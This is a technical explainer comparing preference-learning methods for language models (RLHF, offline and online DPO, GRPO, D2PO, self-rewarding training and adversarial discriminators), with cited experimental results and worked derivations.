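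They favour a sixth explanation, that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. Checking a route through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding the route requires choosing the right turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple rules than complicated ones. A reward model can therefore learn a simple scoring rule from a limited set of pairs, and RLHF then searches only for policies that score well under such a rule. DPO has to search among all policies, most of which would not score well under any simple rule.

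This may seem to contradict the theorem, since a policy and a reward model can express the same preferences. The difference is in how hard each is to learn. A policy chooses one token at a time, so the probability it gives to an early token has to reflect the reward of everything that might follow. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, write the value of an early token as

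β log E[e^(r/β)]

where the average is over the ways in which the reference model might continue.

Suppose a reply is two words long and earns a reward of 2 if its second word is right, whatever the first word is. The reference model gets the second word right half the time after the first word A, and one time in ten after the first word B. With β = 1, A has a value of 1.43 and B has a value of 0.49, so the optimal policy raises the odds of A relative to B by a factor of 2.6. A reward model only has to check the second word, but a policy trained with DPO must also learn which first words tend to lead the reference model to a correct second word.

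If this explanation is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. In one, the model wrote two-word summaries, which took almost no planning. Online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the other, the score was ROUGE-L, which counts the words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. A judge needs the reference to compute this score, and anyone who has the reference could copy it. Online training gave no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, which shows that improvement was still possible.

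In a related test, reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as full-sized ones did, which supports the idea that judging summaries is easy.

Swamy and colleagues' results were consistent with the explanation in every test, but all the tests used summarisation with small models. They predict that the advantage should grow on tasks that need long planning, such as conversations over many turns, but leave testing this to later research.

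### When DPO should win

A simple scoring rule helps only if it is roughly correct. Shi and colleagues worked out what happens when one or both models are too limited for the task, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

| | Policy can represent the best solution | Policy cannot represent it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent true preferences | The methods tie | RLHF does at least as well, and sometimes better |
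| Reward model cannot represent them | DPO does at least as well, and sometimes better | Either can win |

DPO does better than RLHF when the main problem is a poor reward model. RLHF trains the policy to maximise the reward model's score, so better optimisation makes the policy reproduce the reward model's errors more closely. DPO avoids this by fitting the policy directly to the preferences, without a separate reward model. Shi and colleagues suggest that this may explain why DPO beat PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' original experiments, where the reward model was GPT-2 Large, a small model, trained only briefly.

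When the reward model is correct but the policy is too limited to be optimal, RLHF can still find the best policy available, because it optimises the reward directly. DPO fits preferences between pairs of responses, and the limited policy that fits those best may not have the highest reward. Shi and colleagues constructed a case in which DPO still did worse than RLHF, even with fresh responses chosen by a carefully designed sampling method.

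In the lower right corner of the table, if the two models can express the same set of rewards, RLHF and offline DPO tie, but online DPO, which uses fresh responses, can beat both. In the theory, however, online DPO gets true human preferences for every new pair, which a real project would have to pay for.

They tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, using an existing model of harmlessness in place of true preferences. They weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, and the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks. Online DPO did better with the weak reward model, and RLHF did better with the weak policy. When both were weakened, online DPO did better, apparently because the reward model was the weaker of the two.

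Shi and colleagues expect the policy to limit performance more often than the reward model when the two are the same size, because the policy has the harder function to learn. Limited data should add to the policy's disadvantage. They analysed a two-token task with d features, of which only k affect the reward directly. With n preference pairs, the reward model's squared error can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, while DPO's shrinks only in proportion to d / n. DPO does not benefit from k being small because the reference model's output probabilities make many other features relevant to the policy.

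The size of this benefit is hard to judge. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. If 5% of d = 4,096 features are relevant (k ≈ 205), k log d is about 1,700, or 42% of d. The theory leaves out constants that could enlarge or erase this advantage. In Shi and colleagues' experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, the separate reward model ranked responses better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

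### The early wins for PPO

A 2024 comparison by Xu and colleagues suggested that PPO works better than DPO. They tested both methods on dialogue, safety and programming, using Llama 2 and Code Llama models that are now several generations old. On dialogue, GPT-4 rated PPO's response better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 15.2% of the test problems before preference training and 22.4% after PPO. After DPO it solved none and often wrote meaningless fragments of code.

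Xu and colleagues also ran an iterated version of DPO, which generated new responses from the policy, labelled them and trained again. On dialogue, PPO's lead shrank to 36% against 28%. On safety, DPO on the original pairs produced safe responses only 55.4% of the time. Additional SFT on safe responses raised the rate to 71.8%, and three rounds of iteration raised it to 99.9%, slightly above PPO's 99.5%. But the iterated model's answers were still much less helpful than PPO's. Iteration did little for programming, where the model scored 3.2% on CodeContests, still far below its score before preference training.

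These results depended heavily on tuning, and a comparison with untuned PPO could easily have favoured DPO. With a batch size of 64 and none of the refinements that Xu and colleagues recommend, PPO cut the 34-billion-parameter model's success rate on introductory programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches, rescaled rewards and a slowly updated reference model raised the rate to 44.4%.

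### Separating the loss from the fresh data

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closest to separating the two effects in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a comparison run at Meta. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generated the training responses. Offline DPO used responses from the starting model throughout. Semi-online DPO updated the copy every 5, 10 or 100 steps, while online DPO and GRPO used the current policy at every step.

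For mathematics, a verifier checked the final answers, and DPO trained on pairs with one correct and one incorrect solution. For general instructions, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses, and DPO paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. GRPO used the same verifier and reward model. The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and results on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval win rates are adjusted for length and use GPT-4 as the judge, while the Arena-Hard scores use GPT-4o.

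| Method | Copy updated every | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 steps | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 steps | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 step | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

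Fresh responses mattered more than the choice of loss on all three tests. Switching from offline to online DPO, with the same loss and source of labels, added 5 points on Math500, 30 on AlpacaEval and 12 on Arena-Hard. Switching from online DPO to GRPO changes the loss but keeps the responses equally fresh. The two methods differed by 0.6 points on Math500, well within the error. Online DPO was ahead by 8 points on AlpacaEval, and GRPO was ahead by 4 on Arena-Hard.

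Other experiments in the same project suggest that the exact choice of loss matters little. Lanchantin and colleagues tried averaging the DPO loss over every correct–incorrect pair for a prompt, adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss, and adding a term that directly rewards the chosen response. None of these changes made a substantial difference on mathematics.

The responses did not have to come from the latest version of the model. On mathematics, updating the copy every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step. On general instructions, updating it every 100 steps made training too unstable with the settings used, perhaps because the model went through all 1,000 training prompts about every 32 steps. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) points out that even methods researchers call online often work in batches.

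Online DPO was also harder to keep stable. On mathematics, when Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference model fixed, the responses sometimes became very short and accuracy fell. They prevented this by updating the reference model along with the generating copy. They also had to adjust the optimiser to stop training from suddenly diverging. On general instructions, responses grew longer over time because the reward model scored longer ones higher. The adjusted AlpacaEval scores correct for some of this, but a judge model may share other biases with the reward model, so the 30-point gain probably overstates the improvement people would notice.

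The choice of scorer had effects that neither loss could fix. Online DPO on general instructions alone cut the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both general instructions and mathematics raised it to 57.3, nearly as high as training on mathematics alone, and also slightly improved the chat results.

The information argument against RLHF also does not apply to Lanchantin and colleagues' setup. Their verifier has access to the correct answers, and their reward model came from outside the experiment, so the label on each new response adds information. By contrast, Swamy and colleagues' reward model was trained only on the original pairs. In one of their tests, all of the original responses came from the SFT model. When the reward model labelled new samples from the SFT model, the resulting policy only matched offline DPO. But when it labelled samples from the policy after a round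 of DPO, another round of training improved the policy further.

### A comparison with mixed results

A more recent comparison shows how easily other differences can obscure the effect of the loss. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3-4B, on prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless assistants. They first fine-tuned each model on 4,000 example answers from GPT-5.1, then applied either DPO or GRPO. The GRPO reward was the average of a larger model's helpfulness and harmlessness scores. A judge model compared each trained model with its family's original model, and the win rates exclude ties.

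| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| SFT, then GRPO on the scores | 73.8% | 75.9% |

DPO did better than GRPO on Qwen and much worse on Gemma, but the training data differed as well as the loss. For both model families, Wiliński and colleagues used the GPT-5.1 answers as DPO's chosen responses and previously saved Qwen answers as the rejected ones. Gemma therefore learned from pairs in which it had written neither response. GRPO trained on each model's own fresh responses, but its reward did not depend on the GPT-5.1 answers. GRPO also ran for 1,250 steps, compared with 250 for DPO.

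Gemma's result is consistent with DPO working poorly on another model's responses, but the other differences could also explain it. Qwen did worse after GRPO than after SFT alone, which suggests that maximising the two scores was a poor substitute for imitating good answers. Without the SFT stage, DPO did not improve either model, with a win rate of 47% on both, while GRPO reached 72% on Qwen and 68% on Gemma.

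### What developers of open models use

Developers of open models often use both approaches. Offline DPO spread quickly after 2023 because it was simple and worked well on chat. Tülu 3 used DPO followed by online reinforcement learning against a verifier. In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO at large scale, on tasks with and without checkable answers, while Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 still used DPO.

One reason to keep offline training is that it is cheaper, since developers can reuse the same preference pairs for several models. Semi-online training costs more, but is easier to run than fully online training. If developers update the copy of the model that generates responses only every 100 steps, they can generate the responses for all 100 steps in parallel while the policy trains on separate hardware. This saves more time with larger models, which take longer to generate text.

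## How can repeated training rounds use a discriminator to label new data?

New responses must be labelled, and training uses a great many of them. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, needed about 256,000 samples to visibly change a model's behaviour. Few projects can pay people to label that many, so developers leave most of the labelling to a discriminator, which here means a model that scores the quality of responses, not one that detects where they came from.

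The usual procedure is iterative DPO. Developers sample pairs of responses from the current policy, label each pair with the discriminator, train the policy on the labelled pairs, and repeat. Some also update the discriminator between rounds, using new labels from a source they trust more.

### Why old labels lose value

A label on an old response is still correct after the policy changes, but it becomes less useful. Suppose a policy writes summaries, and its most common mistake is inventing names. Training on labelled pairs of its summaries can fix this. Its remaining mistakes may be wrong dates, which hardly appear in the old pairs. Further training on those pairs then only lowers the probability of summaries that the policy has already stopped writing.

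Guo and colleagues point out that the mismatch often exists from the start, because a different model wrote the responses in the dataset. SFT on those responses narrows the mismatch, but preference training then creates a new one. In their summarisation experiment, offline DPO improved at first but got sharply worse after about 3,500 steps, while DPO on freshly labelled responses kept improving.

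A frozen reward model has the same weakness, since it also learned from old responses. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models on 50,000 labelled pairs and checked them against the true scores as the policy changed. Their accuracy on the policy's current pairs generally fell, at some points to about 50%, the level of chance. Some of the decline may instead have occurred because a policy's two responses to a prompt may become more alike as it improves, which makes them harder for any judge to tell apart.

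### D2PO, line by line

D2PO, short for discriminator-guided DPO, spends a small budget of trusted "gold" labels on keeping the discriminator accurate. The discriminator then produces a much larger number of "silver" labels for the policy. Singhal and colleagues first use 1,600 gold pairs to train both models, the discriminator as an ordinary reward model and the policy with DPO. The main loop then runs as follows, with the settings from one of their tasks:

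1. Sample a prompt, and sample two responses to it from the current policy.
2. Add the pair to a pool of candidates for gold labelling.
3. Score both responses with the discriminator, and mark the higher-scoring one as chosen.
4. Update the policy with DPO on this silver-labelled pair.
5. After every 32 silver pairs, take two pairs from the pool and obtain gold labels for them. By default these are the pairs with the smallest difference in score, where the discriminator is least certain.
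6. Update the discriminator on the two gold pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.
7. Update the policy on them as well, empty the pool, and return to step 1.

After 2,000 passes, this run has used 4,000 new gold labels and 64,000 silver ones. The discriminator never trains on silver labels, so errors in them can harm the policy's training but not directly the discriminator's.

Singhal and colleagues tested D2PO on four artificial tasks in which a formula gives the true score:

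| Task | True score | New gold labels | Silver labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique nouns | Number of different nouns in 50 tokens | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| Word collector | Number of 30 listed words that appear in a short response | 4,000 | 64,000 |
| Contrastive distillation | Log-probability under a larger model minus log-probability under a smaller one | 2,000 | 64,000 |
| Mathematical expressions | Closeness of each written step to the correct solution | 2,000 | 32,000 |

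The fifth task was ordinary chat, with gold labels from GPT-4 or from Eurus, a strong reward model. The policies were small, with 7 billion parameters for chat, 1.3 billion for mathematics, and 125 million for each of the other tasks.

### Does refreshing the discriminator help?

Singhal and colleagues began with methods that never refresh their labels. Each had 50,000 gold labels, all on responses from the initial model. PPO and online DPO both sampled fresh responses and scored them with a frozen reward model. Higher scores are better:

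| Method | Unique nouns | Word collector | Contrastive distillation | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 12 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
| PPO, frozen reward model | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| Online DPO, frozen reward model | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

Online DPO performed best on every task. Its lead over offline DPO agrees with Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that fresh responses help. It also beat PPO, which is less expected because both methods used the same kind of scorer. PPO's sensitivity to tuning may explain the difference.

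Methods that collected gold labels during training generally scored higher still, although they used at most 5,600 gold labels in total. To test whether D2PO's silver labels add anything, Singhal and colleagues compared it with a policy that trained directly on the same number of gold labels and no silver ones. D2PO ended with higher scores on word collector and contrastive distillation, and reached its best score sooner on unique nouns. It had no clear advantage on mathematics.

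In one example, D2PO needed 100 new gold labels to reach a score that took the gold-only policy 300. The D2PO paper attributes this result to the word collector task, but the score was about 35 and that task has a maximum of 30, so the example probably comes from the unique nouns task.

D2PO's policy also trained on many more pairs, which could have explained its advantage. To test this, Singhal and colleagues let the gold-only policy reuse its labels. On word collector, its score rose from 12.1 with one update per batch to 16.2 with four, but fell to 12.3 with eight and 2.1 with sixteen. Mixing in older gold pairs did not help. Silver labels seem to be useful because they come with new responses.

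The refreshed discriminator stayed better than chance throughout training, and on some tasks it became more accurate. A few new labels may be enough to keep it accurate. In a small test, five new pairs raised a reward model's accuracy from 48% to 56.5% on unique nouns and from 43% to 57% on contrastive distillation.

The chat results are weaker evidence. With a budget of 500 new labels, which cost $60 per run when they came from GPT-4, D2PO reached higher gold scores than the other methods. But the methods did not differ consistently on AlpacaEval, which neither gold scorer was designed to match.

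*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) applies the same idea to larger models, with GRPO in place of DPO. Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. A stronger Claude model played the human expert, and a copy of the policy model served as the cheap scorer. They measured success as a share of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements.

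With a frozen scorer, the expert's opinion of the responses began to fall within a few hundred steps. Even at the best checkpoint, the policy achieved only 8% of the possible improvement on stories and 39% on experiment plans. When Ye and Benton regularly fine-tuned the scorer on the expert's critiques of new responses, the policy achieved about 80% of the possible improvement on stories with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements, and all of it with 3 times fewer judgements. On experiment plans, it achieved all of the improvement with 10 times fewer judgements.

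A scorer that learned only from the expert's numerical scores went wrong sooner than one that also learned from the written critiques. The method of selecting responses for the expert mattered less. When Ye and Benton put the critiques in the scorer's prompt instead of fine-tuning it, choosing the responses that were hardest for it to score worked no better than choosing at random. Singhal and colleagues likewise found little difference between random pairs and the pairs with the closest scores.

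### A general-purpose model as the labeller

Guo and colleagues' online AI feedback method labels new data with a separate language model instead of a trained reward model. At each step, the policy writes two responses, the labeller sees them in both orders and picks the better one, and the policy then takes a DPO step. The labeller stays fixed, but as the policy changes, it should lose less accuracy than a reward model trained on an earlier policy's responses.

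The policy in most of their experiments was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, and the labeller was the largest. People compared the results with those of offline DPO on human labels:

| Task | Online preferred | Tie | Offline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

The online policy wrote much longer responses, which raters often favour, but for summaries, people also rated its responses higher when lengths were similar.

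This comparison changed the labeller as well as the age of the responses, and the result depended heavily on the labeller. With the largest PaLM 2 as labeller, online DPO beat offline DPO in 82% of summary comparisons judged by Gemini Pro, another Google model. It won 47% with the middle-sized PaLM 2 and only 36% with a labeller the same size as the policy, so fresh responses did not make up for a weak labeller.

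Sharma (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, raised a related objection to AI feedback in general. Many projects take SFT examples from a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5, and preference labels from a stronger one, such as GPT-4. Sharma found that this gap in model strength accounted for virtually all of the improvement from the reinforcement learning stage. Plain SFT on GPT-4's answers did better than the full procedure. A fair test of online feedback therefore has to include a baseline fine-tuned on the labeller's answers.

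Guo and colleagues also tested a frozen scorer more directly. They used online DPO to train one policy with a fixed reward model and another with the large labeller itself. The policy trained with the reward model won fewer than 30% of comparisons.

With a prompted labeller, developers can change the objective without collecting new data. When Guo and colleagues asked for "helpful and very short" responses, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40. People's quality ratings fell too, from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, barely above the SFT model's 3.19.

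A prompted labeller can also give each response a score. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that such scores agreed with human judgements more often than the labeller's pairwise choices did. Its method weights SFT examples using the scores, and it outperformed online AI feedback.

### Letting the policy label its own responses

Using the policy itself as the labeller takes the least compute. Singhal and colleagues used the policy's implicit reward, the quantity inside the DPO loss, to choose the winner of each pair. Training failed to converge on the unique nouns and mathematics tasks and did poorly on word collector. It worked best of all on contrastive distillation, where the true score is itself a difference in log-probabilities. A separate discriminator trained with DPO on gold labels alone did about as well as the reward model, so the DPO form of the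 score did not cause these problems.

This kind of self-labelling is risky because the DPO loss reinforces the policy's existing rankings. The response with the higher implicit reward becomes the chosen one, and the DPO step then widens the gap between the two responses, even if the ranking was wrong. Only the occasional gold label can correct such errors.

Self-rewarding language models judge in a different way. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, prompt the policy to write a short justification and a score out of five, so its verdict can disagree with its own probabilities. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 example answers and 1,630 examples of judging. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each response three times. DPO used the responses with the highest and lowest average scores. Yuan and colleagues did this twice,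 starting each time from the latest model:

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings of pairs | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one DPO round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two DPO rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the responses, and the win rates are not adjusted for length. The model's judging also improved by 3 points without any further judging examples. The original judging examples, which Yuan and colleagues had filtered using human rankings, had improved it much more, by 13.6 points.

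Performance on mathematics and reasoning improved little. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their starting prompts contained too few such problems. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes existing self-rewarding methods as weak on mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps of a solution rather than the whole solution.

A simplified version of the theory suggests when self-rewarding should help. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a model that uses its own log-probability for a response as the reward, and resets the reference model to the current policy in every round. With β = 1, the best policy after each round is

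π_new(y|x) ∝ π_old(y|x) · e^(log π_old(y|x)) = π_old(y|x)²

so each round squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one. If there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.6, three rounds raise this to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96. If it starts at 0.4, they lower it to 0.31, 0.16 and 0.04. The model becomes more consistent, which is an improvement only where it already tends to be right.

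Experiments with prompted judges show a similar divide. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of self-rewarding on safety questions, with GPT-5 as an outside judge of the answers. Three of the four models improved, including Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 89.9% to 92.2%. The smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B's judgments of its own answers had matched GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, compared with 71.8% for Llama-3.2-3B.

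To check whether poor judging caused the collapse, Zhu and colleagues flipped some of the larger model's verdicts. Three rounds of training achieved almost nothing when agreement was reduced to about 81%, and lowered answer quality by 13.3 points when it was reduced to 72%. Training became harmful at a different level of agreement for the smaller model, so these figures are not a general threshold.

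Bad labels can do harm directly, by training the policy towards worse answers, or indirectly, by making the policy a worse judge in the next round. Zhu and colleagues separated these effects by repeating the experiment with a frozen judge. The first update was the same in both versions. Over the next two rounds, starting from 72% agreement, quality fell by another 12.8 points when the model kept judging itself and by 0.1 points when the judge was frozen, so almost all of this further damage was indirect.

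They also tried removing the part of each update that would have changed the model's verdicts on 16 sample answers. In the Llama-3.2-3B run, this raised the final score from 45.4% to 84.4%, still below the model's starting score.

This looks like the opposite of the D2PO result, where a frozen discriminator's performance declined and an updated one's did not. However, D2PO updates its discriminator with gold labels for new responses, whereas a self-rewarding judge changes as a side effect of training on its own judgments.

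### A fixed or an updated reference model

Developers who run several rounds can use the KL penalty to limit drift from the original reference model, as Guo and colleagues did, or replace that model each round with the latest policy.

Suppose the scorer always rates response A above response B by 0.1, and β = 0.1. With a fixed reference model, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A against B by e^1, or about 2.7, however many rounds there are. If the reference model is reset each round, every round multiplies the odds by another 2.7, and after five rounds they have grown 148-fold. This is the same as one round with β five times smaller. Resetting therefore limits how far the policy moves in each round but not in total.

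That freedom can be useful. Lanchantin and colleagues had to update the reference model to keep online DPO stable on mathematics. But updating it also makes mistakes part of the baseline. If wrong labels in the first round make a bad response more likely, the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model continues to discourage that change. After a reset, the penalty is measured from the bad response's new probability, so it discourages correcting the mistake.

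Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, measured how errors build up in this way. They ran three rounds of DPO on Llama-3.2-3B, using a 13-billion-parameter reward model to label new responses and then swapping a set share of the labels at random. One version used the previous policy as the reference model. The other used a merged model, a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far. The table gives win rates against the SFT model after each round, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge:

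| Labels swapped | Previous policy as reference | Merged model as reference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2, 62.0, 63.9 | 58.2, 66.1, 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8, 61.5, 59.7 | 56.8, 62.9, 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0, 55.4, 53.2 | 53.0, 57.4, 58.9 |
| 70% | 49.2, 46.7, 42.8 | 49.2, 48.5, 46.4 |

The ordinary version improved in every round with clean labels, but got worse in the third round when 10% of labels were swapped. The merged reference model prevented this drop, which supports the idea that errors carry over through the reference model. Fu and Xue fitted the merging weights to preference data, which might itself have helped, but a simple average also avoided the drop, with a win rate of 63.7% after the third round. Merging helped with clean labels too, so correcting label errors cannot be its only benefit.

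### What builds up over many rounds

Even without label errors, a consistent preference can change a model substantially. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models a mild version of a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone, then trained them repeatedly on their own output. In the DPO experiments, the chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model without the trait. This imitates users who always prefer the newest version.

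When each round started from the previous round's model, the optimistic and mystical traits grew under a wide range of settings, in some runs until they became extreme. The traits mostly held steady or faded when each round restarted from the original model. They grew in only one such setup, which used a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each round, and that growth stopped after the second round.

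A single round of training changes a model only by a limited amount. These changes accumulate if each round starts from the previous round's final weights, but restarting discards them. The exception is consistent with this explanation, because those settings allow larger changes within a round. Roe and colleagues also reset the reference model to each round's starting weights, so their results do not separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the reference model.

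They recommend restarting as a defence, but this probably also discards any useful progress stored in the weights and not in the new data. The experiments were also small, with only 12 test questions per trait, and none used a judge that could start rejecting a trait once it became excessive.

The amplified models could still seem normal. In most of the optimistic runs, an automatic judge's coherence scores stayed high. But sentences became much shorter, and some of the mystical model's responses became strings of brief, repetitive reassurances. SFT on a model's own output rarely amplified a trait, and when it did, the text usually became incoherent, in one case turning into rows of emojis. Roe and colleagues therefore consider repeated DPO the most worrying of the methods they tested, and suggest that companies watch for faults that users tend to reward, such as flattery.

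Repetition can also grow while the measured quality is still improving. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, trained models to reconstruct a text from another model's internal state. They scored a reconstruction mainly by whether a separate model could answer questions from it, and ran up to six rounds of DPO, each starting from the last checkpoint and using it as the reference model. In one configuration, with a 4-billion-parameter model, the results were:

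| Stage | Score on questions | Outputs in which at least half the four-word sequences are repeats |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.389 | 1.5% |
| After round 1 | 0.472 | 10.8% |
| After round 4 | 0.624 | 36.6% |

The first round added 0.083 to the score, and the next three added about 0.05 each. Because the gains shrank and repetition kept growing, Zhao and colleagues chose the checkpoint by validation performance instead of taking the last one. They chose the round-4 model shown in the table. The training reward had no term for repetition, and a repetitive text can still contain the answer to a question.

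## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for fooling a discriminator?

Most of the discriminators in the previous section scored quality. A discriminator can instead estimate whether a response is a reference answer or came from the policy, and the policy gets a higher reward when its responses are mistaken for reference answers. In the ideal case, the policy learns to give each response exactly as often as it appears among the reference answers, so it learns their mistakes as well as their strengths. SFT on the same answers has the same ideal result, so the practical question is whether adversarial training gets closer to it.

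### From images to text

This kind of training began with images. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two networks against each other. A generator turned random noise into images, and a discriminator estimated the probability that an image came from the training data. The researchers compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

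For any image, the ideal discriminator outputs p_data / (p_data + p_gen), where p_data and p_gen are the image's probabilities under the training data and the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator's only optimum is to match the training data's distribution exactly, at which point the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every image. However, the proof that training reaches this optimum assumes that each step adjusts the generator's distribution directly. Real training adjusts a neural network's weights instead, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that the guarantee does not carry over because it depends on convexity.

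*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) extended the idea to behaviour. The learner had examples of an expert's actions but no reward. Earlier methods inferred a reward that explained the expert's behaviour, then ran reinforcement learning on it, which could be slow. Ho and Ermon instead trained a discriminator to tell the expert's actions from the learner's, and used its output to reward the learner.

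Text was harder than images because a generator can make a pixel slightly brighter, and use the discriminator's gradient to tell whether that would help, but it can't change a word slightly. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) avoided this problem by treating the generator as a policy and the discriminator's output as its reward. This reward is sparse, since a single score for a twenty-word sentence doesn't show which word made it recognizable as generated. To score an unfinished sentence, *SeqGAN* had the generator complete it several times and averaged the discriminator's outputs.

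Text generators also tended to lose variety, a problem called mode collapse. A generator that finds one convincing sentence can keep earning the same reward by repeating it. Early evaluations often missed this. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) noted in *Language GANs Falling Short* that a common quality measure, which counts phrases shared with real text, gives a perfect score to a single good sentence repeated over and over.

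An ordinary language model can also trade variety for quality by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favours likely words. Caccia and colleagues used a test in which a small network produced the "real" text, so they could compute the quality of any sentence exactly. Four published adversarial models scored between 6.9 and 8.7, where lower is better, and an ordinary model scored 9.4. Lowering the ordinary model's temperature to 0.4 improved its score to 5.5. When they compared models with equal variety, ordinary training did better throughout, even though they had tried six times as many settings for their own adversarial model.

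*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap. Its model had slightly better global consistency than an ordinary model but worse local consistency. More recent projects start from a language model that already writes well and use the discriminator only for fine-tuning.

### The minimax objective

For a language model, the contest can use the same Bradley–Terry loss as a reward model:

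max over π, min over D: E[−log σ(D(x, y_ref) − D(x, y))]

Here x is the prompt, y_ref is a reference answer, y is the policy's response, and D is the discriminator's score. The discriminator is trained to lower the loss by scoring reference answers above the policy's responses, while the policy is trained to raise the loss.

In practice, developers usually train the policy on the score D(x, y) rather than on the discriminator's loss, because that loss is almost flat when the policy's responses score far below the reference answers. If a response scores 8 points below the reference, gaining a point raises the loss by only 0.0006, so the policy would get almost no signal when it has the most to learn. Goodfellow and colleagues had found the same problem with images and changed their generator's objective in a similar way.

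### What the ideal discriminator measures

Let p(y|x) be the probability of a response under the distribution of reference answers. The ideal discriminator's score is

D*(x, y) = log(p(y|x) / π(y|x)) + c(x)

where c(x) can be any number that depends only on the prompt. This is the density ratio that Pukdee and colleagues derived for preference data in general. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, give a short proof for the case where a prompt has a finite number of possible responses, each with some chance of coming from either source.

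Take any two responses, i and j, and let d be the score of i minus the score of j. With probability p_i π_j, the reference answer is i and the policy's response is j, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−d)). With probability p_j π_i, it is the other way round, and the loss is log(1 + e^d). Together, these two cases contribute

p_i π_j log(1 + e^(−d)) + p_j π_i log(1 + e^d)

to the expected loss. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives

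e^d = (p_i π_j) / (p_j π_i), so d = log(p_i / π_i) − log(p_j / π_j)

The expression is strictly convex in d, so this is its only minimum. Giving every response the score log(p/π) puts every pair at its minimum, so it also minimises the total. The constant c(x) can take any value, as with any Bradley–Terry scores, and does not affect GRPO.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the result with two possible responses, A and B. The reference answers are A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, while the policy produces A 20% of the time and B 80%. The ideal score is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for A and log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 for B, so the gap is 2.77, or log 16. The 16 means that a reference A is compared with a policy B 16 times as often as a reference B is compared with a policy A (64% of comparisons versus 4%).

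The gap changes as the policy does:

| Policy's probability of A | Policy's probability of B | Score of A minus score of B | Response with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.77 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.39 | A |
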